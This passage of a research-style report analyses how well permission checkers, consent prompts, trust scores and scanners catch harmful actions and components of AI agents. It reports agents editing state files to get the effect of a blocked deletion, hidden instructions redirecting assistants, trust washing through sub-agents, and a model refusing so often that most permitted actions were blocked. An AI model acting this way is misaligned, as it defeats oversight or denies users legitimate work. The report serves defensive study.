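| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | Ambiguous operations work | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous operations work | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

Ji and colleagues say that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. But they also found a gap that a more accurate classifier wouldn't close. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode treats edits inside the project as safe because version control can reverse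 them, but restoring a file doesn't always undo what the edit triggered.

### Stating what the user has authorised

Yang and colleagues examined why the checkers missed so many forbidden actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's file, and the checker approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions that the three agents attempted, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the checkers had to judge those actions without it.

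The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and software component. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the same checkers, with and without the sentence:

| Checker | Forbidden actions allowed: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
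| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figure for Claude Code's original requests is higher than the 54% above because the checker gave different results when rerun on the same 24 actions. One sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces one and increases the other.

Stronger models weren't a reliable substitute. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer whenever an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 only because of these refusals, and the number of permitted actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

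In tests of nine models under a common checking procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them further to 2%. Without a stated scope, tool outputs made no overall improvement. For example, a checker may need the outputs to find out who owns a job, but knowing the owner doesn't help if the checker doesn't know whose jobs the agent may cancel.

A checker sometimes approved an action even when it recognised that the action lacked authorisation. In one run with the scope stated, Codex rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Ordinary software outside the model could often enforce an explicit rule instead, and it wouldn't approve a forbidden action for those reasons.

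When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none attempted a forbidden action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

These results are a best case, because each sentence came from the answer key. Real users may forget a restriction or state it wrongly. The study also included no attackers who adapt to the checker. Still, asking the user once whose files the agent may delete seems a better use of their attention than asking them to approve each deletion.

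### Predicting what a user would share

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn a user's preferences from earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They gave 203 people imaginary tasks and asked which data each person would let an assistant share with its tools. A language model then predicted each person's other choices from some of their answers and the choices of people with similar preferences.

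Overall, 85.1% of the predictions were correct, as were 94.4% of the more confident ones. Accuracy was 66.9% with no past answers from the user, and 10.8 percentage points higher with answers from one to four earlier tasks.

At 85.1% accuracy, about 15 in every 100 decisions are wrong. If the system wrongly withholds an invoice, the assistant has to ask for it or leaves it out of the total, but nobody can take back an invoice wrongly shared with an outside tool. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a system handling invoices should require much more confidence before sharing than before withholding.

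Invoices are also a hard case. Participants chose "always share" for 22.2% of finance requests, compared with 55.6% of entertainment requests, and their answers within finance were less consistent.

Even a perfect prediction of the user's choices would include the user's mistakes. When participants in the study wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They overshared much more often than they withheld data that a task needed.

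### Four designs for the invoice task

Suppose there are 30 invoices this month. The assistant's host could ask for consent in four ways, each of which leans on a different part of the argument for prompts:

| Design | What the user does | What it relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Approves the search, each attachment and the message | Noticing the one bad request among many |
| Ask once | Approves reading and sending mail on first use | Foreseeing every later use |
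| Ask only for irreversible acts | Approves the final message | Understanding what that message will do |
| Consent by selection | Picks the invoices and the accountant | Foreseeing what the assistant will do with them |

**Asking every time** produces more than 30 prompts. The most important one is for the message to the accountant, and it comes last, when the user is least likely to read it.

**Asking once** means the user makes the decision when nothing is wrong. If they allow the assistant to send mail in January, a hidden instruction in March can make it email a stranger under the same permission. The prompt would be safer if it covered only one recipient, such as the user's accountant, and each new recipient required new approval. Refusing permission is also impractical, because the assistant can't finish the job without sending mail.

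**Asking for approval only before irreversible acts**, such as sending an email, saves the user's attention for the email itself. The prompt should show the actual recipient and total, since "allow send_mail?" would repeat the mistake of Android's install screens. The user still has to recognise a wrong address, and probably won't spot a wrong total without checking the invoices.

The host also has to classify acts correctly. Reading an invoice on the user's computer is harmless, but sending it to a PDF service on someone else's server discloses it permanently. An undo feature makes more acts reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems for coding agents in a setup that rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. Rollback works for files, but not for messages already sent.

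**Consent by selection** replaces the prompt with something the user has to do anyway. Felt and colleagues describe an early version, user-driven access control, proposed by Roesner and others. In the invoice task, the user picks the invoices in a file window and the accountant from an address book, and the host gives the assistant access to only those. The user has no separate warning to ignore and can withhold a file by not picking it. As with capabilities, a hidden instruction could still falsify the total, but it could not reach other mail or change the recipient.

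Selection can't cover every access. Wijesekera and colleagues object that phone apps access data too often to tie each access to a tap, and that many legitimate accesses happen without the user starting them. Similarly, an assistant that finds the invoices itself saves the user from selecting all 30. But the accountant rarely changes, so the user could select the accountant's address once and let the assistant search for the invoices each month.

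## How trust scores are computed

A user probably knows nothing about the stranger who wrote a PDF skill, and the platform that decides what the skill may do knows little more. One response is to gather the available evidence and turn it into a trust score, a single number meant to show how far people can rely on a component or agent.

Trust scores are easy to confuse with several other kinds of statement. For the PDF skill, these might be:

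| Kind of statement | Example | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner verdict | "No malware found in version 1.2" | Examine the code for anything the scanner missed |
| Reputation | "4.8 stars from 212 users" | Find out whether the users and their ratings are real |
| Risk estimate | "A 1% chance this year of a leak costing $50,000, so an expected loss of $500" | Compare many such estimates with the leaks that follow |
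| Attestation | "Acme Ltd signed version 1.2" | Verify the signature |
| Trust score | "0.81" | Depends on what 0.81 means |

A trust score often combines scanner verdicts, reputations and attestations. It has a definite meaning if it predicts some event, such as a leak within a year, and records of such events support the weight its designers gave each input.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

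In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks and limits what agents do. Its trust scores run from 0 to 1000. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains why: "A binary trusted and untrusted model doesn't capture reality."

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which is undated, gives this formula:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

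Each component also runs from 0 to 1000, and an agent loses points for particular failures. The last column multiplies each deduction by the component's weight:

| Component | Deduction from the component | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 50 for each policy violation | 17.5 |
| Task success | 100 for each failed task | 25 |
| Behaviour | 200 for each anomaly, such as unexpected tool use | 50 |
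| Identity | 200 for expired credentials | 30 |
| Identity | 300 for having no registered identifier | 45 |
| Identity | 100 for an unverified sponsor, the person answerable for the agent | 15 |

By these figures, failing a task costs an agent more than breaking a rule.

The guide divides the scale into five tiers: untrusted below 300, probationary from 300, standard from 500, trusted from 700 and verified partner from 900. In *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), mosiddi of Microsoft describes a second division into "execution rings", modelled on the privilege levels of a processor:

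| Ring | Score | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Use the full system and change policies |
| 1 | 700–899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 2 | 400–699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, inside a sandbox |

Operators can change these thresholds and the number of rings. The toolkit also has a separate policy engine that checks each action against rules, so an agent with a high score can still be blocked. For example, a rule can require two approvals before an agent deletes anything.

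### A top score without a valid identity

In a weighted average, strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an agent has perfect scores for compliance, task success and behaviour, but it has expired credentials, no registered identifier and an unverified sponsor. Its identity score is 1000 − 200 − 300 − 100 = 400, and its total is

0.35 × 1000 + 0.25 × 1000 + 0.25 × 1000 + 0.15 × 400 = 910.

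That puts the agent in the top tier and in Ring 0, where agents may change policies. The agent would still score 850 if its identity score were zero.

The score of 910 is calculated from the published formula, and the running software might never produce such a case. Under the guide's rules, an unregistered agent starts at 200 and can gain at most 50 points a day, so reaching 910 would take at least 15 days. Other parts of the toolkit should reject the expired credentials whatever the score, but the agent would still rank among the most trustworthy by score.

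The guide's example doesn't match the formula either. Its sample report lists 900 for compliance, 700 for task success, 650 for behaviour and 800 for identity. The formula gives 772.5 (315 + 175 + 162.5 + 120), but the report shows a total of 750. Decay or the daily limit on increases could account for the difference, which Microsoft doesn't explain. Both totals fall in the trusted tier.

### Five versions of one score

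The toolkit's documents also differ on what goes into the score. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the part of the toolkit that handles scores, replaces the guide's four components with five: policy compliance, security, output quality, efficient use of resources, and the quality of interactions with other agents. Microsoft's *Trust and Identity*, a tutorial, has a different set of four and calls the result a risk score, although higher means safer. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, a version of the toolkit for the programming language Rust, has no score components.

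| Document | Date | Inputs | New agents start at | Loss while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration guide | Undated | Four components | 200 to 600, depending on origin | 2 points a day after the first week |
| Technical post | 9 April 2026 | Not specified | Ring 3, so below 400 | Gradual, with no rate given |
| Draft specification | 17 May 2026 | Five components | 500 | 2 points an hour |
| Tutorial | Undated | Four other components | 500 | No rate given |
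| Rust code | Undated | 10 points for a success, −50 for a failure | 500 | 5% an hour |

A new agent with a score of 500 would be in Ring 2 under the technical post's thresholds, although the post places new agents in Ring 3. The tutorial's weights add up to only 85%, so unless something supplies the other 15%, a perfect agent would score 850 and never reach Ring 0. Microsoft's *agentmesh platform*, the page for the Python version, gives another rule, under which a completed task earns 10 points for compliance, 5 for success and 3 for the absence of violations.

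Some of this is normal for software that is still changing. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Rust crate*, the page for a later release, still labels the software a public preview. But a score of 700 has no fixed meaning even within one toolkit as a result, and an operator who copies a threshold from one document may apply it to a score calculated by another document's rules.

The default of 500 could also allow an action when a score lookup fails. The specification requires trust checks to fail closed, so an error should lead to a refusal. But a failed lookup returns 500, which is also the default threshold for allowing actions.

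### Decay

A good record from last year is weaker evidence than one from last week, since the agent's model, tools or instructions may have changed. Most trust scores therefore fall while an agent is idle. How fast they fall makes an enormous difference, as these calculations for an agent that starts at 900 show:

| Time idle | Calibration guide | Draft specification | Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
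| One day | 900 | 852 | 263 |
| One week | 900 | 564 | 0 |
| 30 days | 854 | 100 | 0 |

In the specification, decay cannot lower a score below 100. The guide also sets minimum scores so that agents don't lose access because of planned downtime.

The invoice assistant runs once a month. Under the Rust code's default settings, its score would decay to zero between runs, and each successful run would raise it to 10. An agent new to the system would get 500, so the assistant would score lower than a new agent even after years of faultless work. An operator can turn decay off.

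Recent behaviour can also outweigh older behaviour while an agent is active. In the specification, each new signal moves a component one-tenth of the way towards that signal's value. If the signals have equal weight, the latest seven account for just over half of the component's value.

### Trust ceilings

An agent with a poor score might start a sub-agent with a clean record and act through it, which Microsoft calls trust washing. To prevent this, a parent can give a sub-agent a trust ceiling, the maximum score it can have. With a ceiling of 600, a sub-agent whose components add up to 800 gets a score of 600. A sub-agent's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, so ceilings never rise along a chain of delegation, much like permissions under the narrowing rule.

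The rule compares a sub-agent's ceiling with its parent's ceiling, not with its parent's current score. A sub-agent can therefore get a higher score than its parent, although the specification presents the rule as preventing this. For example, a parent with a ceiling of 900 whose score has fallen to 250 after several violations can still start a sub-agent with a ceiling of 900. The sub-agent's score would be 500, the starting score for new agents. A rule in the calibration guide would help here because it starts a sub-agent at 70% of its parent's score, which would be 175.

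A ceiling also works only if other agents learn the real score. When two agents connect under the specification, the responding agent reports its own score. The other agent checks the signature, the registration and whether the reported score is high enough, but the specification doesn't list a step for comparing that score with an independent record.

When an agent fails, the specification also deducts points from agents that have worked with it, even if they didn't cause the failure. After the most serious kind of failure, the agent loses 100 points and a close partner loses 15.

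### SkillFortify

Microsoft's toolkit scores agents mainly by what they do while running. SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's tool for analysing skills, scores a skill before anyone runs it. It rates four signals from 0 to 1:

- **Provenance** (weight 0.3) is 0 for an unsigned skill by an anonymous author and 1 for a signed skill from a verified organisation that others can rebuild from its source.
- **Behaviour** (0.3) is 1 if an automatic analysis of the skill finds nothing wrong.
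- **Community** (0.2) reflects how many people use the skill, how old it is, and their reviews and reports of problems.
- **History** (0.2) is 1 if the skill has a clean security record.

The skill's own score is the weighted sum of these signals. Scores fall into four levels: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.5 and "formally verified" from 0.75.

SkillFortify's trust levels have names that describe facts the summed score can't establish. For example, a new, unsigned skill by an anonymous author scores 0 for provenance and 0 for community. If the analysis finds nothing and an empty history counts as clean, the skill gets 0.3 for the analysis and 0.2 for its history, a total of 0.5. SkillFortify would then label it "community verified", although nobody has used it. Many ClawHavoc skills started out much like this, with new accounts and no history. The tool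 works mainly from the skill's own files because registries don't yet supply reliable data for the other signals.

A skill that relies on other skills inherits some of their risk. Bhardwaj describes trust as multiplying along a chain of dependencies. For five skills in a row, each with a score of 0.9, that would give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The equation in the paper multiplies a skill's own score by the lowest score among everything it depends on. In a chain of five skills that each score 0.9, the skill that depends on the other four therefore gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it would get the same score in a chain of fifty. A practical advantage of this rule is that it doesn't count a shared dependency twice. However, the score doesn't behave like a probability of safety. If each skill independently had a 0.9 probability of being safe, the chance that all five are safe would be 0.59.

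Because unmaintained packages tend to accumulate unpatched flaws, SkillFortify also reduces a skill's score by about 1% for each day since its last update, which halves it in 69 days. A skill with a score of 0.81 loses its "formally verified" label after eight days, even though its code and the analysis of that code are unchanged. After an update, the tool restarts the day count and reassesses all four signals. That is reasonable for a security fix, but an attacker would also use an update to add hostile code.

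Bhardwaj proves that the score is monotonic, meaning that better evidence about a skill never lowers it. No weight is negative, so raising any signal can only raise the sum or leave it unchanged. Developers can therefore sign a skill or fix a flaw without lowering its score. But the proof holds for any non-negative weights, even badly chosen ones, so it doesn't show that skills with higher scores are safer.

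One experiment tested how much the choice of weights matters by scoring ten invented skills with 100 random sets of weights. On average across the skills, the standard deviation of a skill's scores was 13% of their mean. Around a score of 0.75, that is about 0.1 in either direction, enough to move a skill between levels.

### AgentAudit

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a high average can hide a serious failure. The system examines the record of a finished test task and gives ten scores from 0 to 100, then combines them in a weighted sum called the Composite Trust Score. Preserving the user's instructions and getting correct results from tools have the largest weights, at 0.15 each, because a failure in either spoils every later step. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on the other nine would have a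 Composite Trust Score of 92.

AgentAudit therefore caps the composite at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool results or consistency of execution scores 29.9 or less. This gives the agent with no security a low composite, but it also makes the composite jump at the threshold. If the other nine scores are perfect, raising the security score from 29.9 to 30 raises the composite from 30 to 94.4.

An agent's security score is itself a weighted average of its scores against six kinds of attack. An agent could fail completely against four of them, including jailbreaks and poisoned memory, and still score 30. In practice its other scores would probably fall too, but the cap alone wouldn't catch these failures.

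The researchers tested five models on nine tasks, with one run of each. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, which makes its lead hard to interpret.

On an email task with a hidden instruction, AgentAudit's composite scores conflicted with the classes of behaviour it assigned to the runs. It classed Claude Sonnet 5's run as "unsafe compliance", which means carrying out a malicious instruction, but gave it 91. It classed GPT-5's run as safe only through incompetence and gave it 30. Either the class or the score is misleading for these runs, and someone who saw only the composite would have no reason to suspect a problem.

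### A draft standard for sharing scores

Platforms need a common format to exchange trust scores. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes one for a planned protocol between agents. Like the delegation proposals, the specification is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. Each score is a number from 0 to 1, with a signature and the time it was calculated. New agents should get a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Hood recommends accepting a score for up to 24 hours when an agent only reads data, but for only 30 seconds when it makes a payment.

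The draft lets each issuer choose its own formula, so two issuers can legitimately give the same agent different scores. The signature on a score of 0.78 attests that a particular issuer calculated it at a particular time, but not that it is right.

Hood also gives sensible advice that the toolkit's formula doesn't follow. Issuers should avoid simple averages, because a low value for some inputs, such as proof of identity, should dominate the result. They should also give less weight to compliance with their own policies. A score based mostly on compliance "tells the consumer whether the issuer trusts the agent" rather than how the agent will behave elsewhere. Compliance is the largest component in Microsoft's guide.

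### What the numbers predict

Hood compares trust scores to credit scores, which also come from competing companies with private formulas. The comparison exposes what trust scores lack. A credit score predicts a definite event, a borrower falling seriously behind on payments, and its designers can fit the formula to records of past loans. None of the trust scores described here has an equivalent:

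| Score | Event it predicts | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | None stated | Chosen, with no outcome data cited |
| SkillFortify | None stated | Chosen, with priority for provenance and code analysis |
| AgentAudit | None stated | Chosen; the researchers say they still need to calibrate them |
| Hood's draft | Left to the issuer | Left to the issuer |

A score with chosen weights might still rank components usefully for a person who has time to review only a few, but finding out how well it ranks them requires comparing scores with what happened later. SkillFortify's benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, tested its code analysis. The separate experiments on its trust score checked the algebra without using data on later outcomes.

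If a trust score isn't tied to a defined event, very different agents can also get the same score. Under Microsoft's formula, an agent that has failed ten tasks and one with five detected anomalies both score 750 if their other components are perfect. The toolkit's rules would suspend the second agent, but someone who sees only the score can't tell an incompetent agent from one that may be under an attacker's control.

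Statisticians call forecasts calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In Microsoft's guide, calibration mostly means choosing thresholds to suit an operator's caution. The guide suggests a threshold of 700, 600 or 400 for sending email, depending on how cautious the operator is. To choose between these on evidence, an operator would need to know how much more often agents scoring 400 cause harm than agents scoring 700.

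Collecting that evidence would be slow, because serious harm is rare. ESET classed about one skill in 300 as malicious, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about ten malicious skills, too few to fit even SkillFortify's four weights reliably. Different kinds of harm would also need separate predictions. A user of the invoice assistant might want to know the chance that the PDF skill misreads an amount and the chance that it leaks an invoice. Code analysis could help predict leaks but would reveal little about misread amounts.

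## Whether scanner verdicts and store signals identify harmful components

Nobody has the records needed to fit a trust score to actual harm, so designers build scores from existing signals. Security scanners check skills when authors upload them, and registries and app stores display download counts, ratings and badges. Such a signal should count toward a score only if harmful components tend to do worse on it than harmless ones.

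### Three kinds of scanner

ClawHub runs three scanners on its skills, and each would look for a different problem in the PDF skill:

| Scanner | What it inspects | What it might find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and lists of bad web addresses | A known password stealer | Instructions that give the agent too much access |
| Static analysis | Patterns in the code and text | A script that reads access keys | Whether the skill has a good reason to read them |
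| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | The meaning of the instructions, partly with a language model | An order to read the whole mailbox, in a skill that claims only to extract text | Known malware in the bundled files |

None of them fully shows what happens when an agent uses the skill.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners' results on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. Some of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own tools. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

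The overlap between the scanners had to be fairly small, because SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. But even VirusTotal and static analysis rarely flagged the same skill, though their rates were similar. They flagged 586 of the same skills, when about 343 would be expected if their flags were unrelated.

ClawHub combines the scanner results with other information, such as where a skill came from, to reach a final verdict:

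| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced these verdicts, and the published dataset contains no human labels. The model also received the scanner results, so the high figure for VirusTotal in the last row may partly reflect the weight the model gave that scanner. The table describes how the registry uses its scanners and can't show how often any of them is right.

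SkillSpector flagged a third of the skills that ClawHub classed as clean, but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub classed as malicious. A score that deducted points for each SkillSpector flag would therefore favour the skills classed as malicious in this dataset. Missing results may explain part of the difference, because Koc and colleagues counted them as no flag.

### Scanners compared with human reviewers

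Xiong and Zhang found similar disagreement in June. Three scanners had all given results for 61,990 ClawHub skills, but they disagreed on whether to flag 23,702 of them. Xiong and Zhang then compared the scanners' results with human judgment.

For this they needed skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, and only 276 qualified. Two people with experience in software security independently judged a sample of 180 without seeing the scanner results, then settled their differences. A flag from these reviewers meant that a skill warranted human review, which covers far more than malicious skills. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 276:

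| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged (sensitivity) | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with (precision) | Other skills it left unflagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills needed review. A VirusTotal flag raised the chance that a skill needed review only from 39% to 51%.

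Combining the scanners would have helped little. By my calculation from the published figures, reviewing every skill with at least one flag would have found about 65% of the skills that needed review, compared with 61% using the language-model scanner alone.

The test does favour that scanner, because the test's criterion, whether a skill needs review, is close to what the scanner is designed to judge. VirusTotal is designed to detect malware, but the test counts it as wrong when it doesn't flag a skill that merely has too much access. The 276 skills were less than half a percent of those with complete results, and none had changed since March, so the rates may be quite different for the whole registry.

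### Flags and the surrounding project

Scanner agreement is low outside ClawHub too. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

The researchers suspected that many flags were false alarms caused by examining a skill without the software project it belongs to. A skill that runs commands on remote servers, for example, looks less alarming inside a project for managing servers. They sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analysis had rated as serious risks, then used a language model to compare each skill with its project on GitHub. Of 2,887 skill-project pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

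This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 skills were safe. The model was given only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can write an innocent-looking project around a harmful skill. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc campaign took place. Two people checked 18 of the projects and found them all benign. But if one project in ten were harmful, a random sample of 18 would still contain no harmful ones about 15% of the time.

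A scanner's flag rate can change quickly. In the data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had assessed. By the end of May, the figure in Koc and colleagues' data was 8.0%. Neither study explains the fall, but the registry had more than tripled in size, and VirusTotal's methods may also have changed. If a trust score deducted a fixed number of points for a VirusTotal flag, the deduction would have applied to a much larger share of the assessed skills in March than in May.

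### What a single number hides

Two scanners can give different results for the same skill and both be right. Koc and colleagues describe a skill called granola that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawHub's verdict was clean. The skill does handle sensitive data, but it does so openly.

If a platform simply counts flags, granola gets the same score, one out of three, as a skill that contains a known password stealer and is flagged only by VirusTotal. The platform should remove the password stealer, but users can decide for themselves whether they want granola to copy their notes. Such ties are common, since SkillSpector was the only scanner to flag 26,527 skills and VirusTotal the only one to flag 1,821.

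More detailed warnings can be ambiguous too. SkillSpector warned of possible data exfiltration (data leaving the user's control) in 2.9% of the clean skills and 3.9% of the suspicious ones. A skill that emails a daily summary has to send data, and the warning alone doesn't show whether the user chose the destination.

Even a "malicious" verdict can leave it unclear whom a skill harms. ClawHub gave this verdict to a browsing skill that openly promotes getting past websites' tests for bots. The skill might do exactly what its user wants while harming the websites.

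A single score can also treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, looked up 5,647 browser extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them and had records with no detections for another 3%. Only about 1% had been detected by any antivirus engine. A score that treats "no detections" as "clean" would give nearly all of these extensions the highest rating.

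Xiong and Zhang recommend showing each scanner's version, what it covers and whether its result is uncertain, instead of merging everything into one badge. A platform could then block skills that contain known malware and ask the user about skills that need private data.

### Downloads, stars and ratings

Popularity is a weak substitute for expert review on ClawHub because most skills have too little feedback to show whether users noticed a problem. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment.

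Downloads were more common, with a median of 515 per skill. The researchers tested whether downloads, stars and five other features predicted which skills would still be on ClawHub in July, and none gave consistent results. For example, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain among all the June skills, but less likely among those created by 20 March.

The test measured whether skills stayed listed, which doesn't establish whether they were safe, because an author can withdraw a harmless skill and a harmful one can stay up unnoticed. The study is therefore a reason to distrust download counts as a stable signal, but it can't show whether popular skills are more or less dangerous.

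Holzbauer and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence on that question. On Skills.sh, at least one of the marketplace's scanners flagged 19.3% of all skills, 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installations, and 21.4% of those in projects with more than 1,000 stars. These differences are small, and the flags are poor evidence of harm.

The Chrome Web Store offers better evidence because Google records which extensions it removes for malware. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, compared 10,426 such extensions with 226,762 that had no known problems:

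| | Removed for malware | No known problems |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating, where users had left one | 4.997 | 5 |
| Extensions with no ratings | 52.1% | 31.5% |
| Average number of users | 27,000 | 11,000 |
| Users that the top quarter exceeded | 5,000 | 220 |

Ratings were almost useless for telling the two groups apart. An older study, *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016), found the same for extensions that spied on their users. Their median rating was 4.4, and their ratings were spread much like those of other extensions. This is unsurprising, because users can judge whether a screenshot tool takes good screenshots but can't easily see where else it sends them.

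The malware also had more users on average. This may be because attackers promote their extensions or because Google is more likely to hear about malware with many victims. Some extensions with no known problems may contain undiscovered malware.

A lack of ratings was a better sign of malware than bad ratings were. In these two groups, an unrated extension was more than twice as likely to be malware as a rated one. But every new extension starts without ratings, so a platform that relied on this signal would penalise harmless new extensions too.

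The publisher's record looks more useful. Hsu and colleagues found that developers who had published malware had published an average of almost five such extensions, while other developers averaged less than one. A known malicious extension is therefore a good reason to examine everything else from the same account.

### Badges

The Chrome Web Store also awards two badges. According to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*, the Established Publisher badge shows that Google has verified the publisher's identity and that the publisher has a good record of following Google's rules. Nearly 75% of extensions qualify. The Featured badge is more selective. Before awarding it, Google's staff evaluate each extension by hand, considering its design, store page, use of current technology and respect for privacy.

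A Featured badge means Google's staff liked the extension when they evaluated it. In December 2025, the security firm OX Security reported two extensions that sent users' conversations with AI models to an attacker's servers every 30 minutes. A day later, the more popular one was still in the store with its Featured badge, according to CyberInsider.

Badges also attract users, which makes a badged extension more valuable to an attacker. According to one developer cited by Chipp.in, the store showed an extension almost 300% more often after it became Featured.

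### Extensions that turned harmful through an update

A group known as ShadyPanda ran popular extensions that worked normally while they gained users. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), which summarises research by Koi, says that the group added spyware through updates in mid-2024. Its extensions had more than 4.3 million installations. One of them, Clean Master, had earlier passed Google's checks.

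An attacker can also buy an extension that already has a good record. Chofield reports in *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer* that ShotBird, a screenshot tool with about 800 users, received its Featured badge in January 2025 and later changed owners. The new owner then sent existing users a harmful update (The Hacker News, 2026). QuickLens, an extension by the same developer with 7,000 users, also changed owners and then received a harmful update. Chrome users get no notice when an extension changes owners, according to Make Tech Easier.

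A harmful component that becomes clean may not stay clean. Google removed an extension called "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI" in January 2026 for stealing users' AI conversations. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the extension returned with a clean version in June, but the operator released another unwanted update about five and a half weeks later. In late August it was still in the store, with 200,000 users.

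News reports focus on failures, so these cases don't show how often trusted extensions turn harmful. But an extension with a good record can still receive a harmful update, as they show. Many trust scores are reliable only if an agent or publisher keeps behaving as it has so far, and that behavior can change suddenly under a new owner.

### A verdict covers one version

Components for agents change often. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz and colleagues, 2026) reports 77,773 recorded changes in a study of 8,351 Claude Code plug-ins. The labels on these changes don't reliably show which ones need review. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports from the same study that 74% of the changes labelled as documentation altered instructions that Claude reads while working. Reviewers can usually skip documentation changes in ordinary software, but such a change to a skill may be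 equivalent to new code.

A skill's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test skill that directed agents to an outside web page (Constantin 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR could then change the page without touching the files the scanners had checked. The test collected only email addresses. AIR is the only source for the claim that it reached about 26,000 agents.

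The skill's files contained nothing malicious, so the scanners were arguably right about the files they scanned. A useful verdict would have included a warning that the skill takes instructions from a page its author can change.

Some marketplaces face a related problem because they only link to skills stored elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned GitHub projects. Someone else could have registered the old owners' account names and put new files at the same addresses. ClawHub avoids this by storing the skills itself.

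### Version locking and signing

A platform can lock a component to the version that a reviewer examined by using a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the exact contents of a set of files. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can practically find other files that produce the same one. The platform stores the hash of the reviewed files. Before installing the component, the agent should check that

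hash(files received) = hash(files reviewed)

and refuse to continue if they differ.

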